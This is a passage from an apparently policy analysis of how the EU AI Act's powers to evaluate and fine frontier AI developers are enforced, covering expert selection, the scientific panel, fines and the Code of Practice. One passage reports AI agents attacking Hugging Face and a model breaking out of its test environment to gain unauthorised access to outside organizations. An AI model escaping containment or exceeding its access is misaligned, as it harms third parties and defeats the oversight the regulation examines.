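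The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It may choose them through an open call, from a standing list drawn up after such a call, by public tender, or directly from the scientific panel. Under the July regulation, it must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. The developer of the model being evaluated may object in writing, but the Commission may end the appointment only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert fails the legal criteria.

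These rules are much stricter than anything in S. 2938, but they leave some discretion. The Commission must consider a recent contract, though it does not have to reject the expert over it. It may sometimes have little choice about whom to appoint, because few people outside the companies can evaluate a frontier model. The regulation also does not stop an expert from joining the developer after the evaluation. By contrast, outside lawyers and technical experts who read the Commission's unredacted files on a developer's behalf must report any job they take with that developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation.

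### The scientific panel

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable 24-month terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and most are academics. According to the Commission, no more than three may come from any one country, and it preferred the underrepresented gender when candidates were equally qualified. Members sign declarations of confidentiality, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest so outsiders can look for conflicts.

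The law requires panel members to be independent of AI developers, but the people who know most about testing have often worked for or with those companies. Miles Brundage, whose paper on auditing proposed ways to give auditors deeper access, used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with those companies' cooperation. Such experience is valuable to the panel, and having worked for a developer does not prove that someone is still loyal to it. Still, a member might have to advise on a model that their own organization had tested by agreement with the developer.

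The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs. These powers let outside scientists prompt an inquiry, which the US surveillance court's advisers cannot do. However, the AI Office decides whether to evaluate the model after an alert.

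The panel does not appear to have issued an alert by early December. The European Commission's account of the panel's November 23 meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions none. But the panel had already influenced enforcement by contributing questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Fines and confidentiality

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently refuses access to a model faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to withholding documents, giving misleading answers or breaking the Act's other rules for these models. (Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains no such limit.)

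For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. The minimum fine under S. 2938, $1 million a day, would take 600 days to reach that sum. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which might worry a large company more than the fine.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. If the Commission then imposes a fine, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it. In urgent cases, the July regulation lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. To do this, the Commission must have initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and see a risk of serious damage.

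artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* sets out the other side of the bargain. Officials and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets, including source code. They must also secure the data they collect and delete it when they no longer need it, according to Springlex's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, and the July regulation extends this duty to outside experts. S. 2938 has no comparable rule on deletion. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators in other countries, but only under agreements that guarantee adequate protection.

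In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can release information that a developer claims is confidential if it rejects the claim or decides that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. The developer has a week to object, after which the Commission can set a release date in a reasoned decision. But Article 92 does not require the Commission to publish the results of an evaluation, or even to announce that one has taken place.

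### What the Code of Practice adds

The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, partly fills that gap. Companies may sign it to show that they are meeting the Act's duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories.

The Code's safety chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test each model with systemic risk as part of the risk assessment before release. It allows two exceptions. A company may skip this step if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed. It may also skip the step if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

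After release, the company should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning that both versions write out. Many evaluators have obtained less access by negotiation. But the company still selects the evaluators, as in the invented case.

The Code's duty to publish is weak. A company that has signed the Code sends the AI Office a full report on each model, but publishes a summary only if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer. It may also remove anything from the summary that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. No one outside the company approves these cuts, although the AI Office can compare the summary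 with the full report and complain.

A company can also decline to sign. Meta did so, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. According to Christoph, the Commission warns in its guidelines that companies that have not signed can expect more requests for information. Google signed but warned that some requirements could expose trade secrets and slow AI development in Europe.

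### The first four months of enforcement

The enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as planned. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, had changed other parts of the Act by then, but the Commission's consolidated text shows no changes to Articles 91, 92 or 101. The rules on evaluations entered into force on August 10, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

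The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, described the earlier supervision as very cooperative. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, said it had not written to every developer because it had already been in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

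The AI Office faced a harder case that summer after the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face and a second incident, in which an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organizations. Both companies voluntarily gave the Office documents. It judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Officials asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether any had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

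On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

There is no public sign that the AI Office has used Article 92 to test a model, though it might have begun an evaluation without announcing it. Four months is too short to conclude that the office is timid or captured, since a compliance check has to start with documents. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the threat of compulsory testing made companies answer more fully. But the July regulation's list of what testers may see remains largely untried, and no court appears to have ruled on how much of it a developer must provide. CAISI,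 by contrast, has tested many models by agreement.

### Testing after release

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for when dialogue is not enough. This makes some practical sense, because a safety unit of about 40 people could not test every new model thoroughly. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU argues that the Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks themselves, under threat of large fines or bans.

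The drawback of this power is that it is slow to use. Suppose a developer releases a model on March 1. A month later, the AI Office asks about a vague passage in its safety report and gives the developer three weeks to answer. The answer is also vague, so officials consult the board and, in mid-May, order access within two weeks. If testing takes 30 days, it ends in late June, when customers have been using the model for almost four months and the developer may already have released its successor. In the real case, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, and the Commission was still reading replies in December.

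Long dialogues also risk making officials rely on the developers' explanations. Christoph warned before August that if early dialogues produced only vague assurances, companies would conclude that the AI Office was reluctant to confront them. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

The AI Office is also subject to political pressure. A US president cannot dismiss its staff, but it is part of the Commission, whose members could tell it to hold back if they feared a trade dispute with Washington.

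The EU could reduce the delay without requiring a licence for every release. Developers must already notify the Commission when they know they are developing a model with systemic risk, so the AI Office learns about such models early. It could announce that it will test a few each year, some chosen at random, as soon as they go on sale. Article 92 seems broad enough to allow this if officials present each test as an investigation of systemic risk.

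Compulsory testing before release would be harder to justify under the present law. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers say the Commission therefore cannot act on the summer's two incidents, since both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape onto the internet counts as such testing. The July regulation's power to keep a model off the market suggests that the Commission expects to act before some releases, but an implementing regulation cannot widen the Act. If the courts read the exemption broadly, developers could withhold their strongest internal models from the AI Office until they decided to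 sell them.
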